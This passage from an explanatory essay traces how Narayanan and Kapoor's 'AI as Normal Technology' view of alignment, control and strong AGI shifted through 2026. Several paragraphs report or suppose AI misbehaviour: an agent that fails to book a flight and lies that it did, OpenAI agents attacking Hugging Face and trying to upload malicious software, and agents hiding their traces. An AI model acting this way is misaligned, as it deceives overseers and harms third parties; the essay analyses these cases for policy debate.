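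They all agreed that alignment is unsolved for current systems, and that on the present course AIs "will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Current AIs also should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

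Narayanan and Kapoor had written in April that an over-literal system would fail its early tests. That is consistent with the joint essay, because other misaligned systems may not be as easy to catch. But if gradual adoption reliably removed every kind of misaligned system, there would be little need to treat every system as possibly misaligned.

The limit on power has also become a recommendation. In April, it was mainly a description of what organisations already do, but in Asterisk it is advice to withhold power from AI, and organisations may ignore that advice.

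The joint essay also poses a problem for the incoherence argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor never made. Both camps think AI could match or beat experts on every major current benchmark by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They imagine an AI that gets distracted by the airline's website, fails to book the flight, and then lies that it did. The example illustrates how great ability in one area may not bring ordinary competence in another, although trouble with a website is different from misunderstanding what the traveller wants.

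The two camps' main remaining disagreement is about strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. The median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* authors ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies cannot create strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

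The disagreement over alignment is largely about whether other controls will work on strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful, but that other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but considers alignment extremely important for strong AGI, because it expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

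Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that ordinary controls would hold against strong AGI if it came soon. They say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. A reader could therefore accept everything they say about controlling the AI they expect, and still consider alignment research urgent because of a moderate chance that their forecast is wrong.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026

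In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not of its risks. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

They were writing about human attackers, but the same is true of an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. Protection then depends on containment and on the targets' own defences.

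Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly protected, and they describe the government's efforts on resilience as "underwhelming". The federal government had not taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. In the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they take encouragement from the early internet, where defenders eventually learned to cope with automated attacks. But they concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The precedent suggests that defenders can catch up, though perhaps only after considerable damage.

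In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" something, such as recursive self-improvement, breaks the continuity of progress. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published their main response to that summer's events, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, on 14 September. They looked for a middle position between security professionals, who mostly blamed poor precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a crisis for alignment. They agreed with the security professionals that the incidents were "primarily a security story", and said known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

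They also agreed with the safety researchers that preventing such incidents urgently requires new technical work and new policy. They wrote that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and that control will keep pace with AI only if companies and governments invest enough. They want better methods of control, practical tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies to make sure people use them. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment.

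Kapoor and Narayanan took a somewhat different position in 2025, when they wrote that keeping control of AI required no technical breakthroughs. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called that view "deeply wrong" but allowed that their policy conclusions might be correct. Kapoor and Narayanan still do not say that control needs a breakthrough, but they now say it needs a good deal of research.

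They also admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before widespread use. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The first two admissions weaken the testing argument, which depends on the early stages being fairly safe and the owners being fairly careful.

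Kapoor and Narayanan think that what they call the continuity hypothesis has held up better. They argue that the agents' bad behaviour became widely known, and provoked a fierce public reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. That is a reasonable account of the attack on Hugging Face. But details of an earlier attack, in which OpenAI's agents tried to upload malicious software to a public repository, took at least two months to emerge. Future agents may also be better at hiding their traces.

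"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. It favours identifying specific dangers and building defences against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can already carry out by themselves. This works well for dangers that people have thought of, but an opponent who expects AI to become much cleverer than people will worry most about unforeseen ones.

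In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That explanation is slightly convenient for a company accused of negligence, although OpenAI is also responsible for how it trained the models. OpenAI's account is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's. They prefer control because they judge that it will do more good for the same money, and the incident alone cannot settle whether they are right.

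By November, Kapoor and Narayanan were treating recursive self-improvement as something to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They describe alignment as "only one part" of a broad range of defences. They consider resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central.

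STABL also plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading agents. Kapoor and colleagues will repeat the tests with newer models. If agents start to pass, that will be evidence of the kind of discontinuity in progress that Narayanan said could make the framework stop working, and the case for relying mainly on control would be much weaker.
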